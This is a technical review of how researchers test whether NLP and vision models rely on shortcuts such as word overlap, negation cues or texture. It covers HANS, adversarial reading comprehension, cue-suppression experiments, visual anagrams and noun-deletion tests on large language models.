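The split shows that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, which is why its average over all of HANS, about 55%, is close to what guessing would give. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would get about 67% of the items in the last column right, because two of the labels count as non-entailment.

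BERT's few correct answers came mostly from certain templates. It got 39% right on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", and about half right on clauses that follow words such as "if" or "unless". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

### A wrong rule or unfamiliar sentences

Few people write sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", so the models may have failed because the sentences were unusual. McCoy and colleagues tested people on part of HANS to see how difficult it was. Three linguists averaged 97%, and the 95 of 200 Mechanical Turk workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76%. In an earlier study, workers had scored 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%),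 while the models made nearly all their errors when it was non-entailment.

This rules out general confusion, but it doesn't establish that shared words caused the errors. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" for any short, odd sentence about doctors and lawyers, regardless of overlap, would get the same scores. Adding template pairs that share few words would separate the two explanations, because a model that relies on overlap should stop answering "entailment" on those pairs.

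Ordinary sentences provide some independent evidence. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI and examined the development examples that every copy got wrong. Some had high word overlap but a label other than entailment, which is consistent with reliance on the overlap heuristic, although the paper gives no count.

Other test designs change less of the original text. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) changes the wording of NLI examples but keeps their meaning and label, for instance by replacing "man" with an emoji, so it tests unfamiliar wording without adding a misleading cue. It also cites an experiment in which small edits to ordinary test examples changed the correct label. Accuracy dropped by 10% to 25%, far less than on HANS. Those edits don't target a single heuristic, so they are less useful for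 finding out which rule a model has learned.

### Adding the missing examples

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% the size of the original training set. BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4% against 84.1%). The Decomposable Attention Model still got only 26% of the misleading lexical overlap items right, as expected of a model that cannot represent word order, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

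A model could reach 100% by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training data and tested the models on those. BERT's accuracy rose from 8% to 84% on pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. But it fell from 100% to 0% on pairs whose passive premise does entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The extra data had included passive premises only where the hypothesis doesn't follow, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

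The extra training also improved BERT's accuracy on a separate set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, which compare, for example, a cat and a dog. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had therefore learned something that applied beyond the templates, but not a general rule about word order.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the original failure to both the data and the models, but more to the data. Other tests had shown that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the information it needed to tell subjects from objects, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information for inference. The retraining results support this view. As evidence that the model also matters, they cite SPINN, which did better than ESIM on subsequence and constituent items after training on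 the same data. This evidence is weaker, because the differences are only 4 and 10 points, and later experiments with BERT showed that repeating the training can change such scores by more.

### One hundred training runs

*BERTs of a feather* reports those experiments. The 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MultiNLI training data. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, both of which depend on a number called the random seed.

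| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | about 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap wrong | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence wrong | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent wrong | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0 | 19 | 66 |

On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI examples. They looked practically interchangeable on that dataset, but one copy got two thirds of the subject-object swaps right and another got none. The 0% in the original HANS paper was therefore partly bad luck. Luck does not explain the failure on the subsequence items, because no copy did well on them.

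MultiNLI has few exceptions to the overlap heuristic, which helps explain why the copies' scores on its test were too similar to distinguish them. The training set has 261 exceptions among 392,702 examples. If they are as rare in the development set, about 7 of its 9,815 examples are exceptions. Getting all of them right instead of all of them wrong would change accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Choosing the copy with the best MultiNLI score would therefore be a poor way to find one that avoids the heuristic.

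McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the training loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that training BERT can lead to several of them equally easily. Small differences in the starting weights or the order of examples then decide which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites supporting evidence from later work on the same 100 copies, which found that the copies relying on word overlap and those using word order lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. As remedies, McCoy, Min and Linzen propose models with stronger built-in biases towards certain rules and training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

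The instability persists with newer training software. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies ways to find and remove shortcuts, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The same model scored 9.5% on the misleading lexical overlap items of HANS, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

### Arguments and the word "not"

HANS uses new sentences, but researchers can also build a challenge set by rearranging an existing dataset. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) does this with a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason and must choose the warrant, the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google",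 and the incorrect one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below people without training in the task. The score was surprising because the dataset has only 1,210 training examples and the task requires knowledge about the world. Niven and Kao found that "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples, and that choosing the warrant with "not" gave the right answer in 61% of those. Given only the warrants, BERT reached 71% in its best run.

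Niven and Kao cancelled such cues by adding a copy of every example with the claim negated. The incorrect warrant always supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant correct. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so no word in the warrants can predict the answer. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original examples and tested it on the balanced set, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

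A model that always chose the same warrant, whatever the claim, would get exactly one example right in each pair and score 50% on this set. BERT's score of 50% therefore does not mean that it guessed at random, and suggests that negating the claim had almost no effect on its choice. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is reasonable for this task and this small training set, but the result is only weak evidence of what BERT could learn from more data.

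The dataset's creators came close to finding the problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that their models learned nothing when they added reversed copies to the training set only. They took this as a sign that the task could not be solved by looking at words. With hindsight, it is more likely that the reversed copies had removed the word cues from the training data.

### A distracting sentence

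In reading comprehension, a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. One shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take a phrase of the right kind from it, such as a name or a date. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for this shortcut by ending the paragraph with an extra sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

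For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", added the fake answer "Central Park", and combined the altered question and fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

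Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. When they added a sentence to each paragraph, the average F1 score, which here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. In the four models they examined in detail, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were phrases from the added sentence. This is more direct evidence of the shortcut than HANS offers, because the wrong answer shows which text the model used.

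The drop to 36% overstates the effect of a typical distracting sentence, because the procedure tried up to five sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. With one random sentence per question, the sixteen models averaged about 47%. People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% in that version.

Jia and Liang also retrained one model on paragraphs with distracting sentences added, which raised its score on such paragraphs from 35% to 70%. But when they put the distracting sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and used different made-up answers, the model scored only 39%, little better than the 34% of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers. BERT similarly learned a feature of the corrective examples when it was trained on HANS-like pairs, and then had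 trouble with passive sentences.

### Large language models

A large language model can attempt NLI from instructions alone, without training on MultiNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight such models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. The models answered directly, wrote out their reasoning first, or answered directly after seeing three solved examples from MultiNLI. Each cell in the table gives accuracy where the heuristic is right, then accuracy where it is wrong, averaged over the three heuristics.

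| Model | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step reasoning (%) | Three solved examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 / 85 | 96 / 85 | 94 / 88 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 / 65 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 / 61 | 73 / 57 | 94 / 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 / 82 | 77 / 72 | 77 / 63 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69 / 43 | 72 / 47 | 100 / 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98 / 16 | 55 / 58 | 92 / 24 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79 / 27 | 80 / 28 | 100 / 0 |

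GPT-4 did far better than the BERT models of 2019. It got every misleading lexical overlap item right when it answered directly, but only 73.5% of the subsequence items, some of which also mislead people on a first reading.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the HANS results support this less well than they first appear to. Llama 2 13B improved from 16% to 58% on the misleading items but fell from 98% to 55% on the others, so its average accuracy stayed at about 57%. It had stopped favouring "entailment" without getting better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Mistral 7B became more accurate overall, and GPT-4 hardly changed.

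A model's written reasoning can also contain the shortcut. When Gemini-Pro was asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers, it wrote that the two sentences were "syntactically identical" and answered "entailment".

Another of their tests added an irrelevant true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis, which leaves the label unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy with direct answers fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. But it also fell to 67.4% when the premise contained five repetitions of phrases like "and red is red", which have no negation. Much of the first drop may therefore come from the strangeness of the text. The two tests change different sentences, so the 13-point difference between their results does not isolate the effect of negation.

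These models are several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems. HANS is still used to test models trained on MultiNLI. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, applies it to a version of Llama 2. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat newer chat models, including Qwen2.5-72B, and found that they generally did better at inferences involving metaphors when premise and hypothesis shared more words. This fits an overlap heuristic, but pairs with less overlap also tended to be longer and may simply have been harder. Identifying the heuristic would require knowing whether the extra errors were mostly false answers of "entailment" on pairs with high overlap.

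High scores are also hard to interpret, because the HANS sentences, labels and templates have been public since 2019 and may be in the training data of any later language model. GPT-4 probably had not memorised the whole set, because its results were uneven, but it could still have seen the best-known examples. Testing on new sentences built from the old templates would only partly solve this problem, since a model can learn a template without learning the grammar behind it.

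### Shortcuts from the prompt

The solved examples in Yuan and colleagues' prompts made most of the models more likely to answer "entailment". Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the misleading items dropped from 43% to 3%. Three random examples are hardly enough to teach a model that overlap means entailment, so they may just have shifted its answers towards one label. The clearest case is ChatGLM3-6B, which answered "entailment" to every HANS item and scored 35.6% on a balanced sample of MultiNLI, where always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. So its 0% on the misleading items is probably not evidence of an overlap heuristic. BERT's low HANS scores are better evidence of one, because its 84% on MultiNLI rules out a constant answer.

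A model can also learn a new shortcut from the solved examples in its prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this with examples in which cues such as letters or signs were paired with a particular label. The models followed these cues on new inputs, and the larger models relied on them more. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies the same problem with example length as the cue.

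Size alone doesn't predict how a model will do on HANS. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts, and their Llama 2 results with solved examples fit this. Accuracy on the misleading HANS items fell from 56% for the smallest version to 24% for the middle one and 3% for the largest. With direct answers, however, the middle version did worst and the largest did best, and GPT-4 did better than all three.

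Researchers have begun to look for shortcuts in the reasoning of models that reason before they answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on small arithmetic problems such as $(a-b) \times c$, where the answer is the remainder after division by 38. The model should first work out $a-b$ and then multiply. If $c$ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever $a-b$ is, and if $c$ is 19, the answer is 0 whenever $a-b$ is even. On problems with such values of $c$, the models relied more on skipping the intermediate step.

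A full-size language model's written steps may look sound even when its answer comes from a hint in the prompt. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) therefore classifies a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer is correct with the hint and wrong without it. This tests whether the model needed the hint, which cannot be determined from a plausible explanation. A single pair of answers can still mislead, because many language models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently the second time. Running each version of the prompt several times would separate the effect of the hint from this variation.

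## Tests that remove one cue at a time

Conflict tests show which cue a model prefers, but not how much accuracy it would lose without that cue. Cue suppression measures this loss. Researchers remove or weaken one cue in ordinary test items, leave the rest as intact as they can, and compare the model's accuracy before and after. Unlike the items in conflict tests, the altered items aren't meant to contain cues that point to a wrong label.

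A network that relies more on texture than on shape may lose little accuracy when texture is removed, if it can use shape instead. A loss of accuracy is hard to interpret too, because no operation removes exactly one cue. Blurring a photograph of a cat until the fur disappears also softens the outline and makes the image unlike most training photographs.

### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

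Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately. Their main operations were:

- **Patch shuffling** for shape. A program cuts the photograph into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. In a 3 × 3 grid the squares are about 75 pixels wide, so an eye or an ear often stays whole while the animal's outline falls apart. Burgert and colleagues call this the suppression of global shape. They use a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, to suppress local shape.
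- **Bilateral filtering** for texture. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. Fur becomes smooth, while the border between a dark animal and a bright background stays fairly sharp.
- **Greyscale conversion** for colour.

They checked the operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They measured texture by local variance (how much brightness varies within small windows) and high-frequency energy (how much of the image consists of fine detail). They measured shape by comparing the edges in the altered image with those at the same positions in the original. In the table, a value of 1 means the altered image has as much of the measured property as the original photograph.

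| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The bilateral filter removes about half of the texture by these measures and keeps most of the edges. Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of colour, removes more texture but does more damage to the edges. Shuffling appears to leave texture untouched, but the formulas cap both texture measures at 1, so they could not register any detail added by the seams between squares.

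### What people and networks lost

Twenty people and twelve networks then classified 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Each person saw each photograph once, in one of five versions, for 200 milliseconds. People chose from written category names rather than icons, which might have drawn their attention to shape. A network was counted as correct if it gave the right category a total probability above 0.5. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs some of the observers kept when the photographs were altered.

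| Observer | Without global shape (%) | Without local shape (%) | With texture suppressed (%) | Without colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
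| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after much of the texture was removed but only 28% after the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. A newer training recipe raised the 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. It involves training for longer, erasing random rectangles from the training photographs and pasting parts of one photograph into another. The network may therefore have adapted to cut-up pictures, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

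The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these results support. Geirhos and colleagues had found a preference for texture in images where the cues conflict, and this experiment did not use such images. The ResNet-50 also depended on texture far more than people did, as smoothing reduced its accuracy by about 20% and theirs by about 2%.

The choice of photographs probably made texture look less important than it is across ImageNet. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and these are likely to contain several good cues. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class with texture suppressed, and 24% after 6 × 6 shuffling. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture did in 88% of the classes. The network relied unusually little on local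 shape for classes including corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes for which it relied most on texture, as one might expect of a dog known partly by its coat, but one breed is weak evidence about the other 119 dog breeds in ImageNet.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from shuffled photographs onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its original accuracy when only the lines were added, and 7% when the squares were shuffled. With a 4 × 4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%. The lines therefore caused nearly half as much loss as shuffling did. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the 8 × 8 lines but only 35% when the squares were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues are right that the seams don't explain everything, especially as the lines themselves interrupt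 some contours. But the seams could explain a good part of the 28%, which is the main evidence for local shape.

### What is inside a 37-pixel square

Shuffling preserves whatever lies within a single square, and a square 37 pixels wide can contain an eye, a tuft of fur or both. The outline of an eye is local shape by any usual definition, so "local shape suppression" leaves some local shape in place. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the squares and the contours that run from one square into the next.

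A network could lose a lot of accuracy on shuffled photographs even if it used no contours longer than 37 pixels and ignored the arrangement of parts completely, because most of its patches could contain pieces of different squares. In a network like the BagNet with 33-pixel patches, a patch fits inside a 37-pixel square at only 5 of 37 positions along each side, so only $(5/37)^2$, or about 2%, of all patches avoid the seams. For patches 17 pixels wide, the share is about 32%.

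Smoothing an image with a bilateral filter should largely preserve a zebra's stripes, even though they are a texture, because they have strong edges. In this experiment, "texture" mostly means fine detail with low contrast, and "local shape" includes anything disrupted by cutting the image every 37 pixels.

The safest reading is that the basic ResNet-50 relies more on intact structure some tens of pixels across than on fine surface detail. This is consistent with the result for the cat in elephant skin, because wrinkled skin also has structure of that size. Burgert and colleagues suggest that networks may have relied on local shapes that style transfer carried over with the texture.

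### Medical and satellite images

Style transfer needs objects with distinct shapes and textures, but researchers can shuffle parts of almost any image, smooth it or remove its colour. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets, including images of tissue slides, blood cells and skin lesions, and on five datasets of satellite and aerial images. They compared these networks with ResNet-50s trained on ordinary photographs, and rescaled each accuracy so that 0 was chance and 1 was the accuracy on unaltered images.

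Networks for ordinary photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour, and their results varied a lot between datasets. The satellite networks lost much more accuracy from smoothing than the others did, and they also lost accuracy when colour was removed. This makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas, which have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

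Since all these networks had the same architecture, the differences must come largely from the images and the tasks. Pretraining the satellite networks on ImageNet also changed the results. They lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was removed, but up to 7% more from shuffling.

### Comparing operations that do equal damage

Burgert and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy from shuffling with the drop from smoothing, but the two operations may not be equally destructive. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that accuracy can fall because the model relies on the suppressed cue, or because the operation destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. The edge measures cannot show which explanation is correct. When Jiang and colleagues shifted an image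 sideways by five pixels, its edge scores dropped sharply, although the object was just as recognisable.

The human results give this objection some support. People kept 98% of their accuracy after smoothing but 76% after 6 × 6 shuffling, so the shuffled photographs were harder for them too. However, people may find shuffled photographs hard because they rely on shape, so their accuracy is not a neutral measure of difficulty.

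Jiang and colleagues propose a measure that relies on neither people nor the networks under test. They describe each image with handcrafted features, which are calculated by fixed rules rather than learned. These features record how strongly each colour channel varies at different scales and in different directions, across 21 regions (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths). Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images. These combinations define a space of at most 15 dimensions, in which each image is a point.

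Separability in this space is the ratio $J = S_B / S_W$. The numerator adds up the squared distances between the category averages and the overall average, with each category weighted by its number of images. The denominator adds up the squared distances between the images and their own category's average. $J$ is therefore high when categories form tight clusters far apart. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) compares the altered images with the clean ones in the same space:

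$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose $S_B$ is 600 and $S_W$ is 200 for the clean images, so $J_{\text{clean}}$ is 3. If blurring pulls the categories together so that $S_B$ falls to 300 while $S_W$ stays the same, $J_{\text{cond}}$ is 1.5 and the SDI is 0.5. An SDI of 0 would mean the categories were as separable as before.

Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of two operations, one targeting texture and the other shape, and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values. All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under the texture operation than under the shape operation. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

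But Jiang and colleagues had also changed the operations, replacing the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and patch shuffling with grid distortion. Grid distortion shifts the points of a regular grid and stretches the picture between them, so it bends contours without cutting them. At one fixed setting for each operation, before any matching by SDI, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Three of the other four CNNs also did worse under blur than under distortion, while EfficientNet did slightly better (75% against 73%).

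The order had therefore reversed for four of the five networks before SDI was used, which suggests that the new operations account for much of the disagreement. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, together with rotating the squares in place, and reported much the same pattern as in their main tests, so the shape operation is probably the more important change. Calculating the SDI of shuffled and bilaterally filtered photographs would show how much the matching contributes.

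The handcrafted features are another weak point. If they separate the categories mainly by coarse layout and colour, only a very strong blur will raise the SDI, and a comparison at "equal damage" could match a severe blur with a mild distortion. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their space, starting from up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 images on which they measured the clean separability. With so many dimensions, some of that separability is probably due to overfitting, and almost any change to the images would reduce it. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but they appear to apply different formulas to the same features. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the operations, models, dataset and features they chose.

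The objection to comparing unmatched operations is sound, but the new ranking of texture above shape is no more secure than the one it replaces. Blur is also an imperfect way to remove texture, since it reduced the gradient correlation, a measure of shape, to less than 0.6 in both papers' measurements.

Jiang and colleagues found a clearer difference between types of network. At the fixed settings, five vision transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under either operation, while the CNNs kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. The researchers also used the networks' internal features to predict brain scans of eight people viewing photographs. When the networks received blurred or distorted versions of the photographs, the predictions worsened less for transformers than for CNNs. Some of the transformers had learned from much larger datasets, so these averages don't isolate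 the effect of architecture.

### Two animals from the same pieces

A suppression test can show that a model doesn't need global shape, but not whether the model could use it if no other cue helped. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced both pictures together, so that every piece had to fit into both animals.

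The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. There are nine possible animals, so random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A model that ignores the arrangement of the pieces cannot tell the two pictures apart by their content, and if it answers "wolf" to both, it gets no credit for the pair. The score is absolute, so a model cannot raise it just by becoming worse at recognising textures, as it can with shape bias.

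Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on 72 pairs. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that features along the seams between pieces do not reveal the answer. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size from SigLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. The best models approached the human score but did not reach it.

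Training on stylised photographs and adversarial training both greatly raised the networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on their Configural Shape Score. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64. A high shape bias therefore does not reliably show that a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts.

Doshi and colleagues also studied how DINOv2, one of the better models, used the arrangement. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, so they could restrict which patches it combined in a given layer. When each patch could draw only on others within one or two patches of it, the model's score fell, and it fell most when the restriction applied to a middle layer. Blocking only these nearby connections made little difference.

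The pictures are painted in black on a grey background, a style unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs. SigLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures, so its advantage may come partly from familiarity with paintings. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models could often recognise one picture of a pair. The style therefore didn't prevent recognition altogether, though it could still explain why the models missed the other picture.

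The ResNet-50 results are consistent. The network lost little when Burgert and colleagues shuffled a 3 × 3 grid of 75-pixel squares, and it gained little here from the arrangement of the anagrams' pieces, which are a similar size at 64 pixels wide. People also lost only 3.5% from the 3 × 3 shuffle, yet they are good at the anagrams, so they can evidently use the overall arrangement but seldom need it for an easy photograph. A small loss when a cue is suppressed is therefore weak evidence about whether a person or network can use that cue.

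### Sentences without nouns

In text, researchers can delete a whole class of words, such as nouns. "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a". A reader might still guess from the verbs that these sentences contradict each other, but many other pairs become impossible to judge.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) follow up two studies from 2021 and 2022 in which they and other colleagues deleted words in this way and tested BERT and similar models. Removing the nouns from the test sentences lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI only from 87.9% to 72.8%. When the nouns were removed from the training sentences as well, its accuracy was 77.5%. They now test eight large language models to see whether their accuracy also falls so little and, if so, whether the models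 had memorised the test.

To compare models that start from different accuracies, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact sentences, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on altered ones, and $c$ is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 70% and another from 60% to 50%. The first loses twice as many points, but both keep nearly the same share of their score above guessing. $R$ is 100 × 36.7/56.7, or about 65%, for the first and 100 × 16.7/26.7, or about 63%, for the second.

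Language models also tend to repeat one answer when a text is damaged. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could, by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. The correction raised DeepSeek's $R$ from 22% to 49%, so much of its apparent loss came from a shift towards one label.

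They compared MNLI with ANLI, an NLI dataset for which workers wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. This procedure leaves fewer cues in the hypotheses. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds of data collection.

| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, $R$ without nouns (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, $R$ without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
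| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models had nearly the same results on MNLI although one is more than four times as large as the other. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap to the datasets, not the models.

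Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It is too early to say that reasoning explains this, because the result comes from one model and 400 items per task, without the correction for favoured answers. The paper's claim that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI also exaggerates the contrast. Mistral Large 3, for example, kept 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI.

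### Memory or cues

A model that had seen MNLI during training might recognise an item even without its nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in several ways. They asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a missing word, and it gave the correct word about as often for ANLI as for MNLI once they excluded words it could copy from the other sentence. They also searched public training data from the OLMo project for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, many of which come from Wikipedia, and for 21% of MNLI's premises. They rarely found matches for long hypotheses from either dataset.

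If exposure to the text had made models robust, they should have done better on ANLI and on the items whose premises were in the training data. In 80 comparisons between items whose premises were found there and items whose premises were not, only 7 differences were statistically reliable. These went in both directions, and about 4 would be expected by chance. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and it could not cover the commercial models, whose training data are secret.

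Alternatively, the hypotheses in MNLI may still reveal the label after their nouns are removed. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to separate easy items from hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones, and Qwen3.8-27B's by 2 points less. But it lowered GPT-4o's score by 9.2 points more on the easy items, and several other models showed no reliable difference. The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI itself is therefore limited to some of the models.

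### New sentences with and without cues

The best evidence comes from 368 new items with premises that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have seen the items. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 items they followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid known cues such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia sentence. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only the items whose labels matched the intended ones.

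The table gives the range of $R$ across the models. Grok took no part in the test with only nouns and verbs.

| Words left in the sentences | MNLI-style items (%) | Cue-free items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, a difference that memory cannot explain. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. This change removes function words (small grammatical words), including some of MNLI's strongest cues, such as "no". The models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could label sentence pairs correctly without the usual cues.

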